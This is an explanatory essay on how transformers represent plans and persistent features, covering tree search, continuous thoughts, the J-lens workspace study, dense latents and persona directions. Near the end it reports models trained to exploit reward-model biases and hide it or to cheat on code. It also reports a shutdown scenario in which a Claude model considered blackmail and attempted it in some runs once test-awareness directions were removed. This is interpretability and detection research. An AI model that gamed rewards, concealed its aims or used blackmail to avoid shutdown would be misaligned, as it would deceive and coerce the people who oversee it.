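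A transformer can keep plans apart by putting them at different token positions. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer model with 128 dimensions to find paths in 16-node trees. The model received a root, a goal and a shuffled list of the tree's connections, and had to write out the path from the root to the goal. It succeeded on 99.7% of new trees.

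The model works backwards from the goal. Its first layer stores each connection at one token position and copies the goal to the position where the model will write its next step. Each later layer finds the node above the current one and adds it to the path, so the model can follow at most five connections in one pass. When the path is longer, the model also works backwards from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at the positions of tokens it no longer uses, such as commas, and joins them in the last layers.

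A linear probe recovered the partial paths from the activations at those positions after the fourth layer, with an F1 score of about 0.93. Swapping in activations from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four connections but a large effect on those longer than five. The model therefore uses this extra memory only for paths too long to handle without it.

Two partial paths at different positions can't interfere with each other, even if they use the same directions, just like the copies of each channel on the Sokoban board. So a search can hold several plans at once without more dimensions, as long as there are unused tokens.

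Within one position, the 240 possible one-way connections between 16 nodes can't all have dedicated dimensions, because there are only 128. But the model could build connections from features for the nodes instead of giving each connection its own feature, just as the Sokoban network builds routes from single pushes. The node features would fit easily, taking only 32 dimensions even if each node had separate directions for the start and end of a connection. The probe results don't show which arrangement the model uses.

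The task is also simpler than most planning. A tree has only one path between any two nodes, so the model never has to choose the better of two routes to the goal.

### Many search states in one vector

Some recent work describes networks as searching "in superposition", but it uses the word in a different sense. The models it studies reason with continuous thoughts, which means that at each step they feed their final vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a word.

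Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, studied how this could help a model find out which of two nodes in a network of one-way connections is reachable from a starting node. They proved that a two-layer transformer can do this by keeping every node it has reached in a single vector. After c steps, the vector is

t = (1/√k) Σ uᵥ

where k is the number of nodes reachable within c steps and uᵥ is the direction of node v. The sum runs over those k nodes. At the next step, the vector attends to every connection that starts at one of them and adds the nodes at the other end. The model therefore explores all routes at once, while a model that writes words has to pick one.

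Zhu and colleagues use "superposition" in the physicists' sense of a sum of states. But their proof assumes that the node directions are at right angles, so the nodes don't interfere and each has a dedicated dimension in the sense used here. If four nodes are reachable, for example, the reading is exactly 0.5 along each of their directions and 0 along every other node's. Many features are active at once, which is when overlapping directions work worst.

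To estimate the effect of overlap, suppose the directions were random in d dimensions. The reading for an unreachable node would typically be off by about 1/√d, while the reading for a reachable node would be about 1/√k, where k is the number of reachable nodes. With 768 dimensions and 9 reachable nodes, the reading for a reachable node would be about 0.33 and the typical error about 0.04. With 100 reachable nodes, the reading would fall to 0.10 while the error stayed the same, and with hundreds of candidates the errors would often make reachable and unreachable nodes hard to tell apart. Searching many routes in parallel therefore favours separate directions, or at least a small number of candidates at a time.

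Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer model with 768 dimensions. It solved nearly all the problems, compared with 83% for a 12-layer model that reasoned in words. Although the training data showed only correct paths, the two-layer model's thoughts lay closer to the directions of reachable nodes than to those of unreachable ones, and closest to those of nodes on the correct path. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation based on a simplified version of the model. During training, how strongly a thought picks out the next connections stays limited, so the model keeps exploring several routes.

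The trained model had plenty of room, because the task has a vocabulary of only 40 tokens. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) trained models of different shapes on this task, each with about 15 million weights, and measured their accuracy with and without the continuous thoughts.

| Layers | Dimensions | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
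| 2 | 768 | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8% | 39.7% |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6% | 73.2% |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4% | 70.0% |

Only the wide models relied on their thoughts. Models with 64 dimensions or fewer never got above 68.3%, however many layers they had, and removing their thoughts changed the result by less than three percentage points.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing how limited space affects a search. The construction in the proof stores three separate copies of the vocabulary, so with 40 tokens it needs at least 120 dimensions, plus some for position. A 64-dimensional model would have to overlap some of these copies. If it could easily search in superposition, it should still have been able to use its thoughts, but it didn't use them.

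Other explanations are possible. A narrow model also has less capacity for attention, since at 64 dimensions each of its eight heads has only eight. The 12-layer model with 320 dimensions did poorly too, although the proof's construction would fit in it. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues didn't measure the angles between the node directions, so we don't know whether the narrow models did poorly because those directions overlapped or because the models never learned to search in this way.

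Models that had first learned to predict text didn't search like this. After fine-tuning on the same kind of task, they lost at most one percentage point of accuracy without their thoughts. They seemed to compute the answer in a single pass and then copy it from one thought to the next. Pretraining seems to discourage mixed states. When the researchers gave Pythia-1B, a small language model, an equal mixture of several tokens as input, its last layers moved towards a single prediction, but those of a copy with random weights didn't.

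## Where do language models keep the plans they form silently?

Large language models can also plan without writing the plan down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model started the second line, and it ended that line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit".

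That experiment didn't test whether the planned word had a dimension to itself. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) comes closer. It describes a set of directions that carry planned words and the intermediate results of silent reasoning in Anthropic's Claude models. These directions matter far more to the model's reasoning than most others, but they overlap, and they outnumber the residual stream's dimensions. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that people become aware of information when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once.

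### The Jacobian lens

The researchers found the directions with a tool they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures which words a model becomes more likely to write, now or later, if its activations move slightly in a given direction.

Take the residual stream vector h at one token position in one layer. A small change to h alters the final layer's vector at the same position and at every later one. If the change is small enough, its effect is linear, so a matrix of derivatives (the Jacobian) describes it. The researchers computed these matrices for 1,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged them:

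J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Averaging over all the samples, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards gives one matrix, J, per layer. The model's own matrix W turns its final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, so each row of WJ is a direction in the middle of the network that corresponds to one token. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J, rescale it as the model would, apply W, and list the tokens with the highest scores.

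If a prompt asks how many legs an animal has, a push towards "spider" makes the model more likely to write "8", while in a story the same push might lead to "web". Averaging over many texts should cancel out most of these context-dependent effects and leave the tendency to write "spider" itself.

An older tool, the logit lens, applies W directly to the middle layers without J. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, the J-lens was better at finding words that the model needed for a calculation but never wrote. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens's directions also changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's. But the J-lens's word lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, and in the last few layers they just give the next token.

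### More directions than dimensions

A model's vocabulary contains more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens directions can't all be at right angles. Combining enough of them can produce any activation. The researchers therefore define the "J-space" as the set of vectors that a small number of these directions can produce, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights.

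The J-space differs from a reserved block of dimensions, which contains the sum of any two vectors in it. If one point in the J-space combines 25 words and another combines 25 different words, their sum combines 50 and generally falls outside the J-space.

With 100,000 tokens and 10,000 dimensions, the capacity budget allows each token at most a tenth of a dimension on average, even if the residual stream holds nothing else. The tokens' directions therefore overlap, but some of this overlap is harmless because "limit", "Limit" and the Spanish "lím" stand for much the same concept.

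The overlap also comes partly from the method, since the lens assigns a direction to every token in any model. A better test is how many dimensions the directions occupy. In the early layers, they lie mostly in a small subspace, but in the middle layers they spread over most of the residual stream. If the model kept its plans in a small block of dimensions, the middle-layer directions should have clustered there. Errors in estimating the directions could exaggerate the spread, although they didn't hide the clustering in the early layers.

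Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues (2026) compare this arrangement with the brain in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the workspace theory, which predicts that certain neurons specialise in broadcasting. The J-space uses the same units that carry the rest of the model's information, and none of them specialise in broadcasting.

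Overlapping directions need not interfere much if few words are active at once. At a typical position in the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found about 25 active J-lens directions, which together accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. If they account for exactly a tenth, in equal parts, and everything else is spread evenly over 10,000 dimensions, each active word has 0.4% of the total squared strength, while the other 90% contributes only 0.009% along any one direction. After taking square roots, the word's signal is nearly seven times as strong as the interference. Real activations are less evenly spread, so the margin could be smaller, but a planned word doesn't seem to need its own dimension to be readable.

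The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Features that lay close to a few J-lens directions were active less often than average, but more strongly, at least in the later middle layers. Superposition theory would predict this infrequent activity for features that share dimensions.

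### Changing a plan by swapping words

Reading a planned word from the activations doesn't show that the model uses it. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped pairs of words. They calculated how much of each word's direction was present, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Because the two directions overlap, the researchers had to solve for both amounts together.

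In one test, Claude had to complete a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the J-lens listed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." After the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, so the model was using the planned word to choose what led up to it.

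The same method worked on intermediate steps in reasoning. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8, and "spider" appeared only in the middle layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 such questions, random swaps produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

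Swapping the intermediate word ("spider") worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer ("8"), typically by about 17% of the network's depth. The model therefore seems to use the intermediate word before it has worked out the answer. This makes it less likely that the first swap changes the answer without any reasoning, just because the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8".

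The researchers then represented each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it, without using the lens. They split this average into a part inside the J-space, which usually explained 10–15% of the variation, and the remainder. They tested each part on 90 questions.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The two J-lens directions | 60% |
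| The part of the average inside the J-space | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 6% |

Most of what the model represents about an intermediate concept lies outside the J-space, but the small part inside it has most of the effect on the answer. A probe trained to recognise the concept could easily pick up the larger part, which the model barely uses for this kind of reasoning.

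The J-lens can show the order of the steps in a longer calculation. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", it ranked 21 highest about 71% of the way through Opus 4.5, then 42 a few layers later, and finally 49. Replacing one of these values with a method that didn't depend on the lens took effect at about the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, however, swapping 4 or 17 for another number in the J-space had almost no effect on the answer, so the first addition probably took place outside it.

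### What the model can do without its J-space

The researchers also tried removing the J-space's contents. At each token position, they set the activation along the ten most active J-lens directions to zero. They spared words that the intact model was about to write, to disrupt its reasoning more than its output. The strongest version, which covered the most layers, reduced accuracy on the two-step questions from almost perfect to nearly zero.

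Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, judged whether a text was positive or negative, and found answers in a passage about as well as before, but its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working, probably because it could reread the intermediate steps instead of holding them in its activations.

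The researchers could remove planning and leave fluent writing intact, but this doesn't show that planning has its own dimensions, because they removed a different set of ten directions at each position. In a residual stream with 10,000 dimensions, ten directions make up 0.1% of the space, so features that overlap with them would lose very little. The experiment shows that planning can be separated from the model's other contents at a given moment, which is possible even if every direction is shared. No fixed set of dimensions would have worked, because the J-lens directions span nearly the whole stream and removing all of them would erase almost everything else too.

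Some computations also bypass the J-space, even when they use the same information as computations that go through it. Given a passage in Spanish, the model named Spanish as its language. After Spanish was swapped for French in the J-space, it named French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines at roughly the right width, which requires tracking how many characters a line contains, but numbers appeared in the J-lens lists only when a question asked for the count or for something that depended on it.

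Gurnee and colleagues describe the computations that avoid the J-space as automatic. If they are right, these experiments are better evidence about occasional planning than about a search that runs all the time. The argument for dedicated dimensions depends on the search being active on most inputs. A search that ran that often could become automatic, and its working state might then never enter the J-space.

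### How many plans fit at once

Twenty-five active words can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. After the model had read only the word "shark", for example, the J-lens also listed "whale", "fish", "ocean" and other related words. To measure the limit more directly, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and checked which ones the lens ranked among its top 25 after each comma.

When the words were unrelated, about six of the words the model had already read were present in at least one of the middle layers, but only one or two were in any single layer. When all the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole list appeared by the time the model had read the first few items, including words it had not yet read. When the category changed, for example from animals to colours, the old words disappeared within a few items.

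A search could therefore have difficulty comparing many unrelated plans at one token position. Rhymes such as "fight" and "light" are easier to store together because they have a lot in common, and they might all fit. But if the model represents them as a general category of words that rhyme with "night", the lens could list every one of them even if the model hasn't evaluated any individually. A model can also keep plans apart by storing them at different token positions, as the tree-searching transformer did with its partial paths.

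Calculating seems to take more capacity than keeping a concept in mind. The researchers told the model to think about two things while copying an unrelated sentence. When both were concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, they appeared together about as often as chance would predict. When one was a sum to calculate, the concept and the answer rarely appeared at the same token. The share of trials in which the answer reached the top five words at some point fell from 95% to 72% when the model also had a concept to think about.

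These limits fit the mathematics of computing in superposition, where circuits can share dimensions well only if few of them are active at once. The limits could also come from something else, such as attention heads that pass on only a few items. The experiments measured what was present at each position and didn't test whether interference kept other things out.

### Why these directions stand out

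The rest of the network responds more strongly to J-lens directions than to most others. Between its attention steps, a transformer has blocks of neurons called MLPs, which process each token position separately. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. It did not amplify the directions that single neurons write to any more than random ones. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), far more components read from and write to J-space patterns than ordinary ones, about a hundred times as many in some parts of the network.

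Some attention heads also specialise in copying J-space contents from one token to later ones. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues added a word's direction to the activations and asked the model what it noticed. The model named the word 54% of the time, but only 9% of the time when they switched off the 1% of middle-layer heads that did this copying most clearly. Switching off these heads changed the model's most likely next token in ordinary text at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for other heads chosen at random.

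A direction that many components read is probably important, because misreading it would disrupt many computations. But if 25 out of 100,000 words are active at a time, each word is active only 0.025% of the time on average. By the calculation for two features and one dimension, a feature that rare would need to be about 8,000 times as important as the other feature to get the dimension. Even if a hundred times as many connections made a word a hundred times as important, it would still be far below that threshold. Real networks have many dimensions, so the exact threshold doesn't apply to them, but it illustrates how a feature can be both unusually important and in superposition.

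In an invited commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues that a shared format helps when many circuits produce a concept and many others use it, because they all benefit from one consistent direction for it. A concept that only one circuit produces and only one other reads may not need that direction. A search might therefore put its result in the J-space, where other circuits can use it, but keep rejected plans and partial scores in a private format that the lens can't read.

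### Implanted goals

The J-lens can also detect goals, at least in models trained to have unusual ones. Gurnee and colleagues tested a model that earlier researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this. One of these biases was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate.

At the start of the model's replies, "reward" and "bias" often appeared among the top 25 words. They appeared even when the question was unrelated, such as "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a comparison model without the implanted goal. The logit lens showed neither word.

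A second model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When a user asked it for ordinary code to check credit card numbers, the J-lens listed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" as the reply began. These words were already common after the model trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning rewarded it for cheating. They didn't appear on questions unrelated to code.

A network could store a constant goal entirely in its weights, so the trace that the first model's goal left in its activations is informative. But the words "reward" and "bias" identify only the subject of the goal, and a model trained to ignore those biases might represent the same words. Nanda makes the related point that this kind of training can leave a model representing its training topic nearly all the time. The tests also covered only the start of replies and didn't measure whether the goal had its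 own dimensions, which is a separate question for any feature that stays active throughout a conversation.

### What the lens misses

Each J-lens direction belongs to one token, but many concepts span several. For "blackmail", the lens gives only the fragment "black", and for "photosynthesis" it gives "phot". A second tool, the template lens, is built by averaging activations just before about 12,700 common words, including longer ones. Using it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven in a question about the composer of *Swan Lake* changed the model's answer from "Russian" to "German". But the template lens sometimes gives the final answer at layers where the model is still working on an earlier step.

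The lens also produces an unordered list. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" may all be present, but the list doesn't show how they are related. This is a serious limitation for plans, because a plan to open a door and then pick up a key would give the same list as a plan to pick up the key first.

Gurnee and colleagues think the J-lens only approximates the directions the model uses. In some layers, the MLPs amplified the best-aligned dictionary features even more than the J-lens directions. The true directions could therefore overlap more or less than the measured ones. Determining exactly whether the model uses dedicated dimensions would require knowing the true directions and those of the other features in the stream.

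In *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects that the simpler logit lens already finds much of the same structure, and that Gurnee and colleagues drew the boundaries of the workspace layers after the fact. They acknowledge both points in their paper. Neither point much affects the argument about overlap, because the logit lens also has one direction for every token, and the swaps worked regardless of what we call the layers.

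### How common is silent planning?

The clearest examples of planned rhymes come from Claude models. Nanda and two colleagues repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, using a J-lens they built from 25 text samples. They found similar effects for concepts the model handles in more than one language and for words with typos. Qwen's blocks of layers were less distinct than Claude's.

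Their poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to experimental mistakes or to Qwen being a weaker model. In two-step questions, swapping the intermediate word seemed to work at first, but swapping the answer always worked better. The questions may have been too easy because they used pairs like France and Paris, whose directions are closely related.

These results, together with the uneven planning of the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, suggest that silent planning depends on both the model and the task, so most plan features are probably rare. The studies used different tests, so we can't conclude that larger models always plan more. A failed swap could also mean that the lens found a poor direction for the planned word.

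### Are these plans a search?

A model could plan a rhyme without searching for it. It could retrieve "fight" because that word is often rhymed with "night", and then choose words that lead up to it. That would be planning, because a future word affects earlier ones, but the model wouldn't have compared any alternatives. The arithmetic example involves several steps in a fixed order, with nothing to choose between.

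The couplet from 2025 comes closer to showing search, since "rabbit" and "habit" were both active before the line began. Researchers would also need to find what made the model choose "rabbit". In the Sokoban network, they could strengthen one route and watch it suppress another. The rhyme experiments removed or replaced the chosen word, so they show how the model uses a plan but not how it picked one.

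Gurnee and colleagues examined one simple choice. They gave the model a series of past choices between A and B, ending in A, and told it that the last result had made it happy or sad. After the happy result, the J-lens listed words such as "repeat", and after the sad one, words such as "switch". When the researchers swapped the two strategies in the J-space, the model's next choice reversed in both cases. The J-space therefore held the chosen strategy and affected what the model did. But only the chosen strategy was strongly present there, so any comparison of the two strategies had either finished by then or taken place somewhere else.

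In a more complicated case, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned of its own planned shutdown and of an executive's affair. Before it replied, the J-lens listed "leverage" and "threatening", but the model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. After the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The model seems to have represented an option it normally rejects. However, it also wrote out its reasoning in these runs, so it may have weighed the option in the text. Nanda adds that removing those directions could simply have stopped the model from writing that the situation was a test, which could have changed its later decisions.

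Models may also represent which procedure they are about to run, though the evidence, from Qwen, is preliminary. Nanda's group found that Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" often appeared in the J-lens lists after ambiguous sentences. Pushing the activations away from these tokens' directions made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme, but removing the directions had little effect. A similar feature could signal that a search is under way.

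The scores a model gives competing plans would be harder to find with the lens. A model that compares two rhymes needs some measure of how well each would fit. That measure may not correspond to any word, so it could have a dedicated dimension and still never appear in the lens's lists.

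## Do always-active features in language models get their own dimensions?

The rule behind the prediction covers more than planning. If language models give dense, important features their own dimensions, they should do this for any signal they use on most tokens, such as position in the sentence. Researchers have found many such signals, which are easier to locate than the scores given to competing plans.

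### Directions that are active on many tokens

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a dictionary of directions, called latents, most of which are rarely active. But some are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, and it was unclear whether these represented anything in the model or were artifacts of training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examined them in Google's Gemma 2 2B, counting a latent as dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens.

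In the early layers, some dense directions track the distance from the start of the sentence or paragraph, while others distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words like "the" and "in". In the last layer, some change the chance that the next token starts with a particular letter, and one for the letter R was active on 16% of tokens. Others adjust how confident the model's predictions are. The researchers could explain fewer than half of the dense directions, and they suspect that some are mixtures of several rare features.

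Dense directions tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A sparse autoencoder's activations can't be negative, so it needs two directions to describe one feature that takes both positive and negative values. In the last layer, the 21 dense letter directions made up a fifth of all the dense ones, so about 105 of the dictionary's 16,384 directions were dense. Depending on how many form pairs, the features they describe would need between 50 and 105 of the residual stream's 2,304 dimensions, or 2% to 5%, so the model could give each feature its own dimension.

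To test whether the dense directions were an accident of training, the researchers removed the subspace these directions span from the last layer's activations and trained a new sparse autoencoder on what remained. It learned far fewer dense directions than the original. Removing the same number of rarer directions did not have this effect. The dense signals therefore seem to occupy a small, fixed part of the residual stream.

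This doesn't show that only dense features use that subspace. If rare features also had components in it, the new dictionary could have learned the parts of them that lie outside it. A more direct test would measure how much of each rare feature's direction lies inside the dense subspace. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions has about 2% of its squared length in any given 50 of them, so a much lower figure for rare features would mean that the model keeps them out of the dense subspace.

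The best sign of separation comes from the last layer, where about 40% of the dense directions, but very few others in the dictionary, lie partly along directions to which the model's output matrix gives almost no weight. A signal there can be active on every token with little direct effect on the scores of possible next tokens. It can still affect them indirectly, because the model rescales the whole vector before computing the scores, and a larger signal shrinks everything else. When the researchers removed one of these directions, the model's confidence changed, but much less if they held the rescaling fixed. The model therefore seems to keep some dense signals away from its output features, although those signals could still overlap with each other.

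### A direction with changing contents

Some dense directions in the middle layers don't seem to have a fixed meaning. In one text, a direction was active on facts about a casino, and the opposite direction was active on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two directions were active on healthcare and a press conference.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues pushed the model's activations along pairs like this one and asked another language model which topic the continuation was closer to. For several pairs, the continuation usually moved towards the topic that the direction had marked earlier in the same text. When that model saw examples from other texts instead, it couldn't tell which topic was closer for 53% to 80% of the continuations, compared with 2% to 5% when the examples came from the same text.

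One explanation is that the model uses these directions as registers that hold the current topic, but the researchers can't rule out that the directions stand for something general that is hard to put into words. If the directions are registers, they resemble the slot that a recursive search would need for its current subgoal.

### Huge activations that never change

Other persistent signals are very large but carry almost no information. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few activations can be 100,000 times larger than the rest. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, these appear at only two coordinates, and only on the first token of a text and the first full stop or line break, with values that barely depend on the text.

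*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) recounts that setting these activations to zero makes the model much worse, but setting them to their average over many texts changes almost nothing. The model depends on the values, but they carry no information about the input, so they work like a bias.

The model seems to need this bias because each token has to divide a fixed total of attention among the tokens it can see, even if none of them is relevant. Massive activations draw most of that attention to the tokens that carry them, and those tokens pass on nearly the same vector every time, which adds a constant to the attention output. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that massive activations did not form when researchers trained GPT-2 with explicit biases for this purpose.

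This fits the argument that a constant goal needs no dimension, as long as the architecture has a better place for it than the activations. Standard attention has no bias of the right kind, so the model builds one out of activations. A constant goal could also be represented there for the same reason.

The two coordinates in LLaMA2-7B aren't clearly dedicated dimensions, since they can carry other information on tokens that have no massive activations. Tokens with massive activations can carry little else. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), these tokens become nearly constant vectors after the model rescales them, because one huge value makes all the others negligible. In effect, the model reserves one or two token positions for massive activations. Some models don't depend on this arrangement, since Owen and colleagues found that suppressing massive activations in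 them is harmless (cited in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, 2026).

### Do frequent tokens overlap less?

If frequent features get more space, a language model's directions for common tokens should overlap less than those for rare ones. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) measured the overlap between token directions in four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Liu, Liu and Gore treated each token as a feature and used the row of the output matrix that scores it as its direction.

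Every token had a non-zero vector, although there are far more tokens than dimensions. The average squared overlap between the directions of two vectors was roughly 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, which is close to the minimum possible for that many vectors. The models' loss also fell with width at about the rate expected from this overlap. The researchers conclude that language models are in strong superposition, meaning they represent all the features and let them overlap.

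We can't use an average over all tokens to check whether the frequent ones overlap less, because giving dedicated dimensions to the 100 most common tokens out of 50,000 would lower the average by only 0.4%. Tokens are also a poor test of the rule because hardly any are dense. A token's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the most common of 50,000 tokens would make up about 9% of a text and the tenth most common less than 1%.

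The same paper does show an effect of frequency in a toy model. Liu and colleagues trained networks to store 1,000 features of unequal frequency in 10 to 100 dimensions, varying the weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks the weights a little at each step. With enough weight decay, the networks gave the most frequent features nearly separate dimensions and dropped most of the others. When the researchers reversed the setting, so that it pulled each feature's vector towards length 1, the networks stored all the features in superposition. The frequent features had longer vectors and overlapped less, with an average squared overlap of about 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. This group could include up to about m²/2 features, or 450 in a network with 30 dimensions, which is too many for each to have its own dimension.

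A change in the training procedure was therefore enough to determine whether frequent features got their own dimensions on the same data. If language models are like the second group of networks, a frequent feature should have less interference than a rare one, but it should still have some. But the toy model doesn't show what happens to a feature that is always active. In its standard version, where a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, even the most frequent feature was active on only about 13% of inputs.

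### When overlap helps or does more harm

Dense features could also overlap with others because the overlap is useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of toy network to store which of 10,000 words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. Words that often occur together ended up with overlapping directions. For example, the presence of "December" in a passage raised the network's reading for "Christmas", which usually made that reading more accurate.

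Weight decay encouraged this kind of overlap, whereas it removed superposition in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, probably because the features in those experiments were independent. One feature's activity therefore didn't help the network read another. In real text, a network can keep its weights smaller by storing what related features have in common. A dense goal and the plans that usually go with it might overlap for the same reason, without much harm to either.

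When two features are unrelated, the same overlap between them does more damage if one is dense, because they are active together more often. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore propose a measure that combines the overlap between two features with how they are used together. They found that some sparse autoencoders reduce overlap mainly between features active at the same time. A fair test of the toy-model rule would need a measure like this, because an average of angles weights dense and rare features equally.

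### Directions for a model's character

A language model's character may be the closest known thing to a persistent goal, since it can affect every reply in a conversation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how researchers find a persona vector, the direction for a character trait. They take the model's average activations over responses that show the trait and subtract its average activations over responses that don't. This always gives one vector, so it can't show how many dimensions the model uses for the trait.

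Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters answer questions in 275 roles, such as a jester or an oracle, and averaged the activations for each role. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the differences between roles. The main direction ran from fantastical characters to roles like "consultant", and the models' normal behaviour lay at the consultant end. The researchers defined the assistant axis as the difference between the average activations in normal behaviour and those in the other roles.

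A model's position on this axis isn't constant. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to their normal character when helping with code or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. The model therefore seems to recompute its position from the conversation instead of carrying a fixed value forward. A bias could not replace this signal, because a bias is constant and the signal varies.

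The axis also doesn't have a dimension to itself in the strict sense, because it overlaps with the directions for traits such as "transparent" and "dramatic". Lu and colleagues compared it with other roles and traits, so their comparison doesn't show how much it overlaps with features unrelated to character. The directions that separate the roles accounted for 19% to 34% of all the variation in activations during ordinary chats. That is a lot for character alone, so these directions may well carry other information.

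A trait can have a low-dimensional summary without having a dimension reserved for it. Suppose a trait consists of 100 habits, such as hedging or writing in lists, whose directions are at right angles. If the habits are equally strong, the persona vector is their sum, and its cosine similarity with each habit is 0.1. A single number could then measure the trait, even though 100 other features contribute to that number. A feature stored along this vector would have a capacity of 1/(1 + 100 × 0.01), or 0.5.

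Steering experiments are weak evidence about whether the axis has its own dimension or shares one. Lu and colleagues kept activations along the axis from falling below a threshold in several layers of two of the models. This reduced harmful responses to prompts that asked for a harmful character by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. If the axis carried much of the information those tests need, performance should have fallen. But the method changes nothing when the activation is already above the threshold, and slight overlaps with thousands of features would do little damage, so performance could have held steady even if the axis shared its dimension.

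### Persistent features are not always dense

Averaging can also reveal persistent features that were not chosen in advance. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) averaged a model's activations over each message in a conversation and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. Averaging mostly cancels details that change from token to token but preserves properties such as topic and style. When the model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, this autoencoder identified a feature for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while an ordinary one identified only features for digits and numerical reasoning.

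In a test reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a language model preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a message 77% of the time. The averaged features were worse for picking the right message out of ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for ordinary features, which often identify specific words.

The averaged dictionary used about 128 of its 32,768 features per message, so the average feature was active in 0.4% of messages. A feature can stay active for an entire message and still be very sparse, because density depends on all the inputs in training. A goal that a model pursues throughout one conversation but in few others is sparse for the same reason.

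*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) splits Gemma 2 2B's activations at each token into a slow part, which can be predicted from earlier tokens, and a fast part, which is new. The slow part made up 74% to 81% of the total size but explained only 11% to 17% of the variation, while the fast part explained about 65%. Much of the slow part is therefore large but changes little, like the always-active feature that ranged only from 0.8 to 1. Ordinary sparse autoencoders mostly captured the fast part.

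The slow and fast parts were nearly at right angles at any given token. However, the method builds both parts from the same dictionary, so a direction can belong to the slow part in one text and the fast part in another. The result therefore doesn't show that the model reserves dimensions for slow signals.

In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trained a dictionary of features with a learned decay rate for each feature. A feature that keeps 99% of its value at each token, for example, loses half of it after about 69 tokens. Most features faded quickly, but a small group faded slowly. The slowest 1%, or about 164 features, identified the subject of a passage nearly as well as features the researchers had selected using subject labels.

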